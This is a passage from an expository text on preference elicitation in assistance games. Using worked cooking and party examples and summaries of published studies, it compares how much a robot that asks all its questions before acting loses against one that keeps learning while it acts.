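The left side is the expected reward with the original question, and the right side is the expected reward when the person chooses directly. For each θ, the left side takes a weighted average of the policies' values, which can't exceed the largest of them.

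The robot earns 0.85 by asking the spicy-food question. If it instead asks "Would you like the hot stew or the mild stew?" and the person chooses correctly, it earns 1. The spicy-food question loses 0.15 because its answers don't always match the person's taste.

Taken to its limit, the theorem yields the question "Which of all possible policies is best?" A truthful answer would settle every decision, and Cohn (2016) points out in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* that no other question can be worth more. But a kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10^1000 policies that assign one action to each state, too many for anyone to read.

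Even a choice between two policies can be too complicated for a person to make, since each policy covers every situation. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask about short sequences of actions instead. Their method first builds a good question about policies by adding one policy at a time. For a choice between two policies, this guarantees at least 75% of the expected reward from the best such question. The method then looks for a question about short sequences of actions whose answer best predicts which policy the person would have chosen.

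In a simulation, a robot collected rocks for a person who wanted only some of them. When the robot could offer only two options, its questions were more valuable than those of earlier methods. But with ten candidate reward functions and eight options, questions about short sequences were much less valuable than questions about whole policies, because it is hard to find eight short sequences from one starting point that are equally informative. In terms of the theorem on asking first, the easier questions missed some of the useful information that questions about policies could obtain.

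When the robot can ask more than one question, questions that offer a choice between single policies are no longer enough. Cohn gives an example with four options in which any ranking is possible and the robot can ask two questions with two answers each. If it first asks whether the favourite is among the first two options or the last two, it can always find the favourite with its second question. If it can only compare one option with another, the first answer rules out just one option, and one more question can't always identify the favourite among the remaining three.

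If all 24 rankings are equally likely, the best the assistant can do with these comparisons is find the favourite of three options, which is the overall favourite with probability 0.75. In the diner example, the broader question "Do you eat meat?" helps because it separates beef and chicken from cheese and tofu without asking the diner to rank any two dishes.

### Learning everything from one move

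Sometimes the robot doesn't need to ask, because the person's first ordinary action reveals what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates this with a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third, and then the robot adds a fourth. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns +1 and each incorrect block −1.

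Suppose the person puts her block at the side if she wants the first shape and on top if she wants the second. After this one move, the robot knows which shape she wants, and in both cases it completes the shape by adding its own block at the side. They earn 2 either way, the same as if the robot had known the shape from the start.

The paper proves a general version under two requirements. First, when the person takes the robot's likely reaction into account, her best moves for each goal must differ from her best moves for every other goal. Second, these moves must let the team earn as much reward as it could if the robot already knew the goal. The robot can then learn the goal from one move, and the team earns that full reward.

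The theorem on asking first doesn't cover this game, because the person's block changes the structure and the problem isn't communicative. The gap is still zero, because no policy can beat a robot that knows θ, and here the robot does equally well by learning from a single move and then acting.

This depends on the person choosing her move with the robot in mind. Suppose she builds as if she were alone, and puts her block at the side half the time when she wants the second shape. A block at the side could then mean either shape. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, its probability after seeing this move is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape if she wanted the first.

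The result also assumes perfectly rational players, meaning they almost never choose a worse action. It does not settle what happens when one move is best for several goals, so that the robot learns something about the goal but not everything.

### Noisy and inconsistent answers

Noise makes it harder for early answers to replace later evidence. Suppose the robot asks the spicy-food question once, and later sees whether the person reaches for the chilli jar. Both clues have the same error rates as before, and the errors are independent. The answer alone earns 0.85. With both clues, it cooks the hot stew if both are positive, the mild stew if both are negative and the medium stew if they disagree, and earns

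0.405 + 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.90.

The question and the jar are equally reliable, but neither makes the other redundant. The gap is 0.05 because the robot can't generate the second clue from a single noisy answer.

If the robot can ask again without penalty and the errors in her answers are independent, asking first can come close to optimal assistance. With two early answers, the robot earns 0.90, and seeing the jar as well would raise this to about 0.93, so the gap falls to roughly 0.03. With more answers, the robot becomes almost certain of her taste and the gap shrinks towards zero.

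Asking again doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time. If she says yes to be polite, she will probably say yes again, and the second answer will add no evidence. What she does with the chilli jar can still give the robot new evidence. A robot that treats her repeated answers as independent violates the condition that its response model is correct, and it will become too confident.

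Some sets of answers don't fit any reward function. A person might prefer hot stew to medium, medium to mild, and mild to hot. If the response model allows no mistakes, every value of θ then has probability zero and Bayes' rule gives no posterior. Cohn avoids this in his experiments on questions about which action to take in a state. He assumes that the person names an action with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and then acting optimally, and α measures how reliable she is. No action has probability zero, so the robot can still learn from contradictory answers, though its conclusions are weaker. If α is low, each answer carries little information, and the robot needs many more answers to replace what it could learn later.

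### A question for every situation

Even with perfect answers, a two-phase robot may need to ask an enormous number of questions to replace later evidence, because it has to ask in advance about every situation that might affect its decisions. An assistance robot can wait to see what happens and then ask about that situation.

Suppose any of ten ingredients might turn out to be missing, and the person has a favourite substitute for each. If only the basil is missing, an assistance robot asks one question. A two-phase robot has to ask before anything turns out to be missing, so it needs ten answers. If the person's favourite substitute also depends on what else is missing, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations to ask about. Under the theorem, these questions carry no penalty and the gap is still zero. But Cohn and colleagues, in their paper on delayed answers, call the effort of stating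 preferences for every possible circumstance prohibitive. Zhang and colleagues note that people leave out preferences about unlikely situations, which sometimes arise.

A limit on the number of questions can make asking first worse than optimal assistance, even if there is no penalty for asking. Suppose the market will have either fish or beef, with equal probability, and the person is equally likely to want each one hot or mild, independently of the other. The robot can make only a hot or a mild version, and can ask one question. If it asks before going to the market, half the time it asks about the right food and gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it has to guess, for an expected reward of 0.5, so its average is 0.75. If it asks after seeing what the market has, it always gets 1.

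Cohn studied this choice in simulations where a robot could ask one question at any time. Under his rule, the robot acts now and asks later if the best next action is the same whatever the answer. On a small grid, the rule raised the robot's average score from 0.715 to 0.869 when its question was about how the world responds to its actions. When the question was about rewards, the robot scored 1.23 whether it followed the rule or asked at the start. According to Cohn, this is because any information about where the rewards are helps the robot before it sets off.

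## How much is lost when questions are costly?

A penalty for asking questions can hurt a two-phase robot more than it hurts an assistance robot, because the two-phase robot has to ask in advance about things that may never come up. It either takes the penalty for answers it won't need, or asks less and guesses.

### A ceiling on the gap

In a communicative problem, the gap can't exceed the cost of the questions plus the value of whatever they leave unknown. To see this, take any query phase, however well or badly designed. Let C be its expected cost, which is all the reward the robot gives up by asking (including any loss from delay). When the questions end, the robot has a belief b that depends on the answers. It plans on the mean reward and can expect to earn

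V*(b) = max Σ_θ b(θ) V(π; θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π for the acting phase. The whole two-phase policy is therefore worth E[V*(b)] − C, where the expectation runs over the answers.

Let V_told be the expected reward of a robot that learns θ at the start for free. No assistance policy earns more than V_told, and the best two-phase policy earns at least E[V*(b)] − C. So

gap ≤ V_told − (E[V*(b)] − C) = C + (V_told − E[V*(b)]).

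The part in brackets is the value of perfect information that remains after the query phase. This ceiling holds for every query phase, so the phase with the smallest total gives the lowest ceiling. An empty query phase costs nothing and provides no information, so it gives the same ceiling as before, which is the value of perfect information at the start.

With three stews on the menu, the starting ceiling on the loss is 0.3. The spicy-food question raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 0.85, leaving 0.15 to gain. If the question costs 0.05, the ceiling falls to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. If it costs more than 0.15, asking no questions gives the lower ceiling.

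Calculating V*(b) takes planning, but a cruder bound from Cohn and colleagues needs only the rewards. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε, the values of their best policies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Under any fixed policy, switching from one reward function to the other changes the reward at each step by at most ε, so the total discounted reward changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The best policy for one function therefore loses at most that much value under the other, and the other function's own best policy does at least as well.

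Now apply this to the true reward function and the mean reward R̄_b. Averaging over θ and the answers gives

remaining value ≤ E[ max |R(s, a; θ) − R̄_b(s, a)| ] / (1 − γ),

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. This step uses the theorem for two definite reward functions, so it avoids the flaw in the printed bound for two beliefs.

If the largest error in the mean reward averages 0.02, the remaining value is at most 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and at most 2 when γ = 0.99. The bound is often loose. For a single dinner after the spicy-food question, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out, the bound is 0.25 and the true remaining value is 0.15. The bound also includes errors that can't affect any decision. If the robot doesn't know how much the person enjoys eating in general, its estimates for every dish may be wrong by the same large amount, but it will still pick the right dish.

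### One missing ingredient

The gap can come very close to its upper bound. Suppose the robot will meet one of n equally likely situations, and it finds out which one only after it has started work. For example, exactly one of ten ingredients will turn out to be missing, and each has two possible substitutes. The person is equally likely to prefer either substitute, independently for each ingredient. The right substitute earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts c from the reward, where c is less than 1/2.

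The assistance robot starts cooking, finds that the basil is missing, and asks about basil. It earns 1 − c.

The two-phase robot has to ask beforehand. If it asks about m of the n ingredients, it has the answer it needs with probability m/n and otherwise guesses, so it earns

m/n + (1 − m/n)/2 − mc = 1/2 + m(1/(2n) − c).

Each question adds 1/(2n) and costs c, however many the robot has already asked. The robot should therefore ask about everything, which earns 1 − nc, or about nothing, which earns 1/2, whichever is larger. Choosing each question after hearing the earlier answers doesn't help, because an answer about basil gives the robot no information about thyme.

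With ten ingredients, the results are:

| Price of a question | Assistance | Two-phase | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.05, the two-phase robot can do no better than guess, even though one question costs only a twentieth of what a good dinner is worth. The gap between the two-phase robot and the assistance robot is largest at this price, 1/(2n). At higher prices, the two-phase robot asks no questions, so further increases hurt only the assistance robot.

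The ceiling is the smaller of nc and 1/2, and the gap is exactly c below it, because the assistance robot asks one question and incurs a penalty of c. With 1,000 situations and a penalty of 0.0005 per question, the gap is 0.4995 out of a possible 0.5. A small penalty per question therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap. The two-phase robot has to prepare for every situation, so the total penalty for a full set of answers matters more.

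The gap is much smaller when the task repeats. Suppose the robot cooks ten dinners, each with one random ingredient missing, and each question subtracts 0.05 from its reward. The two-phase robot now asks all ten questions, because it can reuse the answers, and earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The assistance robot asks about each ingredient only the first time it is missing. On average, about 6.5 different ingredients go missing, so it earns about 9.67. The gap is 0.17 over all ten dinners, compared with 0.45 for one.

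The other change links the preferences. If a person who wants the stronger substitute for basil wants the stronger one for everything, one early question settles all ten cases. Both robots then earn 1 − c, so the gap is zero.

A limit on the number of questions has a similar effect to a price. Suppose both robots get k free questions and no more, with independent preferences and a single dinner again. The assistance robot needs only one and earns 1. The two-phase robot earns k/n + (1 − k/n)/2, so

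gap = (1 − k/n)/2.

With ten ingredients, the gap is 0.45 for one free question, 0.25 for five and 0.05 for nine. In the earlier market example, with two foods and one question (n = 2, k = 1), the gap is 0.25.

### The separate loss from a fixed list of questions

Fixing the list of questions in advance can also lose reward, as it did with the four kinds of diner, but this loss isn't part of the gap. In the missing-ingredient example, fixing the list loses no reward, because no answer affects what to ask next.

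Computer scientists measure the loss from using a fixed list with the *adaptivity gap*. This is the worst-case ratio between the best strategy that reacts to earlier outcomes and the best strategy that doesn't. A two-phase robot can use either kind of strategy.

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, calculate this ratio for a broad class of problems. A decision-maker picks up to k items from a list and sees how each one turns out only after picking it. The outcomes are independent. The score is *monotone* (adding an item never lowers it) and *submodular* (an item adds less when the decision-maker already has more). The adaptivity gap is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so in every such problem some fixed list gets at least 63% of the best possible score. The theorem also covers more general limits on which items can be picked, called matroid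 constraints.

The worst case can be pictured as a robot sending messages to a busy person. The robot can send 100 messages to learn ten separate preferences, and she replies to each message with probability 0.1. If the robot has to fix its list of messages in advance, it does best to send ten about each preference. It then learns each one with probability 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 6.5 preferences on average. If it can move on to the next preference as soon as it gets a reply, it learns about 8.8. With m preferences, m² messages and a reply rate of 1/m, the share of preferences learned approaches 63% with the fixed list and 100% with the adaptive approach as m grows.

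Asking about preferences resembles this problem when the questions concern separate matters, getting an answer carries no penalty, and each further answer helps less than the one before. Without these conditions, the limit of 1.58 may not hold.

Answers are often related. Suppose the person's favourite recipe is in one of ten books, and the robot can make two requests. It can ask which book the recipe is in, or ask to see a book. A robot that reacts to answers asks which book the recipe is in and then asks to see it. A robot that must choose both requests in advance can do no better than ask to see two books, so it finds the recipe a fifth of the time. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh use a similar example to show that with n related items, reacting to answers can do at least n/2 times as well as a fixed list.

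Answers can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose the robot can cook fish or beef, and asks, "Do you want the same as yesterday?" Her answer and what she ate yesterday are each useless alone, but together they show which dish she wants. The second piece of information is worth more than the first, so the score isn't submodular.

When each question carries a penalty, asking another can lower the total, so the monotone condition no longer holds. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the ratio can then be arbitrarily large. Suppose one reply is worth 1, each message gets a reply with probability 0.1, and each message carries a penalty of 0.0948. The best fixed list has a single message and earns 0.1 − 0.0948 = 0.0052 on average. A robot that keeps sending messages until it gets a reply sends ten on average and earns about 0.052. This is ten times as much, but the difference is less than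 0.05, so a large ratio can go with a small loss.

*Min-sum cover* suits cases where every question keeps the person waiting. Each step adds a penalty equal to the utility the robot has not yet secured. If Q is the most utility it can expect to reach and u(t) is what it expects to have after t steps, the total penalty is the sum of Q − u(t) over all steps. The aim is to be useful soon, whereas the previous problem scored only the final result.

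*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) shows that the adaptivity gap for min-sum cover can grow at least as fast as n/log n, where n is the number of possible questions. The example is a search for a threshold. Suppose a person accepts any amount of chilli up to some limit, and the robot can ask about 1,023 different amounts. The robot can find the limit in ten questions by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. A list of questions fixed in advance has at most an even chance of finding it within n/4 questions, or about 255, so it needs at least n/8 questions on average, or about 128.

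This example requires the robot to find the limit exactly. If a small error in the amount of chilli barely affects the dinner, 15 evenly spaced questions are enough to narrow the limit to a sixteenth of the range, though halving the remaining range with each question takes only four.

### When to stop asking

A two-phase robot that chooses its questions as it goes must also decide when to stop asking. A common rule is to continue as long as the best available question is worth more than it costs.

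Cohn, Maxim and colleagues prove in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* that this rule is optimal for a robot that can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and then follows one policy permanently. They measure the gain from an answer as the value of the robot's new plan minus that of its old one, both calculated under its new belief. With three stews on the menu, switching away from medium gains 0.12 if the answer to the spicy-food question is yes and 0.19 if it is no. The average gain is the same 0.15 as before, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is lower than that.

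The rule can overvalue questions for a robot that will keep learning. In one test, the rule gave a value of 0.021 to a question about how the world responds to actions. When the robot also received one random piece of information afterwards, the question added 0.016, and with two pieces it added 0.012. An assistance robot should therefore value early questions less than a two-phase robot does, because the two-phase robot learns nothing later.

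When a robot can ask several questions, the one-question rule can also make it stop too soon, because it values each question as if it were the last. Suppose the menu has only hot and mild stew, the robot is 90% sure that the person likes her food hot, and her answers are right 80% of the time. If she says "mild" once, the robot is still 69% sure that she likes it hot and cooks the hot stew anyway, so one question alone is worth nothing. If she says "mild" twice, the probability of hot falls to 36% and the robot cooks the mild stew instead. Two "mild" answers come up 10% of the time, so two questions are worth 0.1 × (0.64 − 0.36) = 0.028. If each question costs 0.01, the robot should ask once and ask again only after a "mild", but under the one-question rule it asks nothing.

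Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for an agent that must give up some reward to check how good its own actions were. When the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, the best strategy is to check for a while and then stop for good. If the agent skips a check, it has the same information at the next step and less time to use what a check would reveal, so checking is worth no more than before.

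The paper's remedy is to estimate how many observations in a row, m, it would take to change the agent's decision. The agent pays to observe while the total price, cm, is less than a chosen multiple of the reward it expects to lose by committing now. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this method never quite beat the other methods, but its performance held up better across different prices. The paper also points out that some rewards aren't worth observing at any price because every policy collects them, such as the reward for the starting position in chess, which comes up exactly once in every game.

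### Asking and then committing

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-question rule to assistants built on large language models. At each turn, the assistant either asks a question or commits to a final action, so the method is two-phase. The language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want and predicts the user's answer in each case. From these estimates, the assistant calculates how much each question should improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise commits to an action.

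They tested the method on four tasks:

- guessing an animal from a list of 100, where a right answer earns 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient conversations, where a right answer earns 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five earlier choices
- shopping online from a request with details missing

The rival methods either never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked when the language model judged it necessary, or asked until the model reported enough confidence in its answer.

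Confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking, as one illustration shows. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a rule that waited for 90% confidence took 17 questions to identify an alpaca. The value-of-information rule stopped after eight, with the correct answer at 55% confidence. In the medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information rule continued to 13 and changed its answer, because the penalty for a mistake was ten times as large there.

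Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, although they tuned the rivals' settings and not their own. The advantage depended on the price. On the combined animal and medical task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were:

| Price of a question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
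| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest question cost, the best competing method never asked questions. With correct probabilities, the value-of-information rule can't do worse on average than never asking, because it asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The negative score therefore suggests that the language model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals.

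The method also lost narrowly when the penalty for each question was very small. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the combined task, while asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. At a penalty of 0.05, the method led by 9.07 to 8.30. On flights, it did better than asking any fixed number of questions, and it asked about 1.5 on average, compared with three or four for its closest rival.

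### Acting first and accepting corrections

A two-phase robot, which asks first and then commits, can't learn from a correction made after it acts. Suppose a robot can cook hot or mild stew, both equally likely to be right, and serving the right one earns a reward of 1. Getting a truthful answer from the person reduces the reward by 0.10, so asking first earns 0.90. If the robot cooks at once and serves the wrong stew, the person sends it back, which reduces the reward by 0.04, and the robot serves the right one. Cooking at once therefore earns 1 half the time and 0.96 the other half, for an average of 0.98. A two-phase robot can't do this, so the gap is 0.08, just below the ceiling of 0.10.

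Asking first would be better if a correction cost more than 0.20, twice the cost of the question. A correction can cost more than a question and still be the better choice, because the robot needs it only when it guesses wrong.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this comparison into their stopping rule. The value of acting is the expected reward from the action plus the expected net gain from acting again after a correction. The value of asking is the expected value of acting after the answer arrives, minus the cost of the question and the answer. The assistant asks only if asking has the higher value. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the probability of a correction is one minus its confidence in the most likely interpretation of the request.

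The rule was tested on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings. A language model played a user who had one meaning in mind, and another model scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, while in the other the user could reject the answer and explain what was wrong. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit and a penalty that rose steadily beyond it.

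The rivals included a method that chose questions to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, with the same message costs, and one that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level. These are the averages with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, where the two methods with word limits allowed 300 words per message from the assistant and 150 from the user:

| Method | Corrections allowed | Questions | Corrections | Score |
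|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | no | 5.18 | – | 0.550 |
| Value of information | yes | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Uncertainty reduction | no | 8.18 | – | 0.529 |
| Uncertainty reduction | yes | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Uncertainty threshold | no | 3.86 | – | 0.522 |
| Uncertainty threshold | yes | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |

When the user could make corrections, the value-of-information assistant asked fewer than half as many questions. Its total interruptions fell from 5.18 to 3.63, and its answers improved slightly. At the tightest word limit, however, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The uncertainty methods also became more accurate, but they interrupted the user more often in total because they could not account for the possibility that a correction might burden the user less than a question.

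This comparison comes close to measuring what a two-phase assistant loses by not learning after it acts, since this assistant learns after acting only when it receives corrections. But neither version is the best policy of its kind, and the simulated user may have been too demanding. People who reviewed a sample of the conversations agreed with 64 of the 71 answers the simulated user accepted, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often, which would save effort but also give it less to learn from.

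When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it scored higher by answering directly, without asking questions, than by using any of the interactive methods. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so one reply could satisfy users with different meanings in mind. Such a list makes asking a question less useful, as the medium stew did.

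## How much is lost when answers come late or early actions cannot be undone?

When a person can't answer immediately, a two-phase robot has to either stand idle until the answer comes or start without it and never use it. An assistance robot can start work and still use the answer later, but this helps only if it can change its plan or has work to do that doesn't depend on the answer.

### A late answer

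Suppose a robot has 100 minutes to help a woman prepare for a party. She wants it to spend the time either making jam or baking cakes, and both are equally likely. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each minute it works on the right task and 0 for every other minute. At the start, it can ask her which task she wants without penalty, but she is in a meeting and will take 20 minutes to answer.

A robot must clean up for 4 minutes before changing tasks. The assistance robot sends its question and starts on a guess. If the guess is right, it earns 100. If the guess is wrong, it earns nothing for 20 minutes, cleans up for 4, and works on the right task for the remaining 76. Its average is (100 + 76)/2 = 88. The two-phase robot can't start work during its query phase, so it waits for the answer and earns 80, which is 8 less.

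Now suppose the first choice is final, because there is only enough sugar for one recipe and it all goes in at the start. A robot that starts on a guess earns either 100 or 0, for an average of 50. Both robots therefore wait and earn 80 each, so the gap is zero.

If the answer takes d minutes and changing tasks takes s minutes, starting on a guess earns 100 − (d + s)/2 on average, and waiting earns 100 − d. The assistance robot should start early only if s is less than d, and it then earns (d − s)/2 more on average than it would by waiting. Making actions harder to undo increases s, so the robot gains less from starting early.

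The two-phase robot does much worse if its query phase ends before the person can answer, perhaps because its designers allowed only ten minutes for questions. It then has to guess, and because it learns nothing while acting, it earns 50 on average. The assistance robot still earns 88 if it can change tasks. If it can't, it earns 80 by keeping both options open for 20 minutes, much like the option-preserving agents in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*.

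| Can the robot change tasks? | Can the query phase last until the answer? | Two-phase | Assistance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, in 4 minutes | yes | 80 | 88 | 8 |
| no | yes | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| yes, in 4 minutes | no | 50 | 88 | 38 |
| no | no | 50 | 80 | 30 |

Irreversibility hurts a robot that must commit early, but not one that can wait. For example, a robot that has to start one of the tasks immediately and hears the answer after 20 minutes earns 88 if it can change tasks and 50 if it can't. A two-phase robot that waits for the answer earns 80 in both cases.

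If the two-phase robot is 80% sure that the person wants jam, it earns 80 whether it waits for the answer or makes jam without asking. An assistance robot that can change tasks starts on the jam and averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 76 = 95.2. The gap of 15.2 is the largest for any starting belief, including even odds. At 90%, the two-phase robot skips the question and earns 90, while the assistance robot earns 97.6, so the gap falls to 7.6.

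### Work that does not depend on the answer

The robot may have a better option than guessing or standing idle, such as washing jars and cake tins if the person will need both.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies an AI agent in this position. To complete its task, the agent must finish some independent work and learn one missing requirement. In the paper's running example, an agent buying supplies for a manager doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, but it can still collect suppliers' prices. In each period, the agent can either work or search old records for the requirement. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching while it waits. If the agent finds the requirement before the manager answers, it withdraws the question.

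Leaving searches aside, the loss from waiting in this model always equals the shorter of two times, the wait for the answer and the time the independent work takes. If the answer takes 20 periods and the independent work takes 15, an agent that works while it waits finishes after 20 periods. A two-phase agent waits for 20 and then works for 15, so it finishes after 35 periods, a delay of 15.

Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with more independent work can do better by asking sooner. Searching takes time that the agent could spend on that work, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. Once the independent work is finished, searching no longer delays it, so the agent has more reason to check the records before interrupting the manager. Their model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the agent knows how likely the records are to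 contain the requirement.

### Planning the question and the wait together

Since an answer's value depends on where the robot is when it arrives, Cohn and colleagues choose the question and the interim plan together. They score a question q and an interim plan π, starting from state s, by adding three terms:

Q(s, q, π) = c(q) + E[ R̄(s₀, a₀) + γ R̄(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(τ−1) R̄(s_(τ−1), a_(τ−1)) ] + E[ γ^τ V*(s_τ, b′) ]

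The first term is the penalty for asking the question, written as a negative number or zero. The second is the mean reward, under the robot's present belief, that it collects during the τ steps before the answer arrives. The third is the value of the robot's situation when the answer arrives, averaged over how long the answer takes, the state s_τ the robot has reached by then, and the new belief b′ the answer produces.

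In the party example, there is no discounting and the question is free. If the robot starts on a guess and can change tasks, the terms are 0, 10 and 78. It earns half a point per minute for 20 minutes, and then has either 80 or 76 useful minutes left, an average of 78. If it waits, the terms are 0, 0 and 80. If the first choice is final, starting on a guess lowers the third term to 40. The robot has to consider both the second and third terms, because using only the second would always lead it to start at once, and using only the third would always lead it to wait.

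Their algorithm, JQTP (Joint Query and Transient Policy), finds the best combination of question and interim plan. For each possible question, it lists the states the robot could be in when the answer arrives and the beliefs the answer could produce, then calculates the value of the best plan for each pair of state and belief. Averaging these values over the answers gives each state a single final payoff. This leaves an ordinary planning problem, in which the robot collects the mean reward until the answer arrives and then receives the payoff for the state it has reached. JQTP solves this problem for every question and picks the question with the highest total, along with its interim plan.

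Like the one-question stopping rule, the calculation treats each question as the last one, and the robot repeats it whenever an answer arrives.

Cohn and colleagues tested JQTP on a simulated robot that configures a machine for a user. The machine has three components, each of which can be one of three types. The robot takes one step to select a component and another to assign its type, which it can't change afterwards. Every step before the machine is complete lowers the reward by 0.2, and γ is 0.9. The robot starts with ten equally likely candidates for the user's preferences, in which each type is worth between 0 and 3. It may ask only one question, at the start, about which type the user would choose for one component. The answer arrives two steps later.

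The study compared four ways of behaving, averaged over 180 different sets of candidates. In order of score, with the best first, they were:

- choosing the question and the interim plan together, with JQTP
- following the plan the robot would have followed without asking, and choosing the best question for that plan
- never asking
- waiting for the answer before doing anything, and choosing the best question for that

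Waiting for the answer performed worst, even though the robot couldn't undo its assignments and asking was free. Two idle steps add 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 in penalties and multiply all later rewards by 0.81, and the benefit of the answer was smaller than that loss. JQTP did best by asking about a component whose best type was uncertain and, while it waited, assigning types to the components it was more certain about. With the fixed plan, the robot sometimes had to ask a less useful question because it would already have configured the more important component by the time an answer came.

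Waiting and never asking are both two-phase policies, so the experiment suggests a positive gap. It doesn't give the gap's exact size, because the best two-phase robot would choose between waiting and not asking separately for each set of candidates.

### When asking changes the world

The theorem on asking first assumed that early questions take no time. In practice, the pan may cool while the robot asks, or the robot may have to walk to another room. If the robot can return to where it started, the loss is limited.

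Suppose the query phase lasts k steps and the world may change during it. Keep the theorem's other conditions, so that the early answers can still replace all the later evidence that the best assistance policy, π*, relies on. Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that questions carry no penalty apart from the time they take, and that the robot can always return to its starting state within D further steps on average. Then

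gap ≤ k + D.

To prove this, let the robot ask its questions, return to the starting state, and run the two-phase copy of π* from the earlier proof. Imagine that it gets extra time at the end to make up for the time it spent asking and returning. It would then earn as much as π* on average, because it starts from the same state. Without the extra time, it misses at most 1 per step, for k + D steps on average. The rewards it collects while asking and returning can't be negative, so they can only reduce the loss. (This assumes that the kitchen works the same way at any time of day.)

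The bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. With k = 5 and D = 10, the robot loses at most 15, which is 15% of the maximum reward over 100 steps and 0.15% over 10,000. If the task goes on forever and rewards are discounted, the robot starts π* late instead of missing the end. It loses at most 1 + γ + … + γ^(k+D−1), which is about 7.9 for the same k and D if γ = 0.9.

Research on reinforcement learning uses a similar measure, the *diameter*. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) defines it as the smallest expected number of steps from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The bound above needs only a route back to the start, so D can be much smaller than the diameter. *REGAL* (2012) uses a related argument, that an agent can travel to a better state and act optimally from there. So with rewards between 0 and 1, the long-run advantage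 of starting in the best state can't exceed the expected time to reach it.

For example, a robot makes one pancake a minute on a wood-burning stove for 100 minutes. The person wants them all sweet or all savoury, with equal probability, and each pancake of the right kind earns a reward of 1. Asking her takes the robot away from the stove for one minute. The fire goes out during that minute unless the robot has first spent a minute adding wood, and relighting it takes ten minutes.

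The assistance robot adds wood, asks its question and makes 98 pancakes of the right kind. The two-phase robot can't add wood before asking, so it asks, relights the fire and makes 89. The gap is 9 pancakes, below the bound of 1 + 10 = 11. It would still be 9 if the robots cooked for 1,000 minutes.

If nobody can relight the fire, asking first ends the cooking. The two-phase robot does better by guessing, which earns 50 on average, while the assistance robot still earns 98, so the gap is now 48. Over 1,000 minutes, it would be 998 − 500 = 498. When early actions cannot be undone, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

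### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

A robot that cooks with wild mushrooms could poison someone, which is much worse than letting a fire go out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how many questions a learner needs to ask when some mistakes cannot be undone.

At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and its *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were.

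The agent can still learn from one situation how to act in another if *local generalization* holds. Under this assumption, copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the present one. The difference in risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations.

This isn't enough to make a small number of questions safe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the run, T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning the agent is almost certain to reach a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

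The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. A separate coin flip for each section determines which action is safe, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

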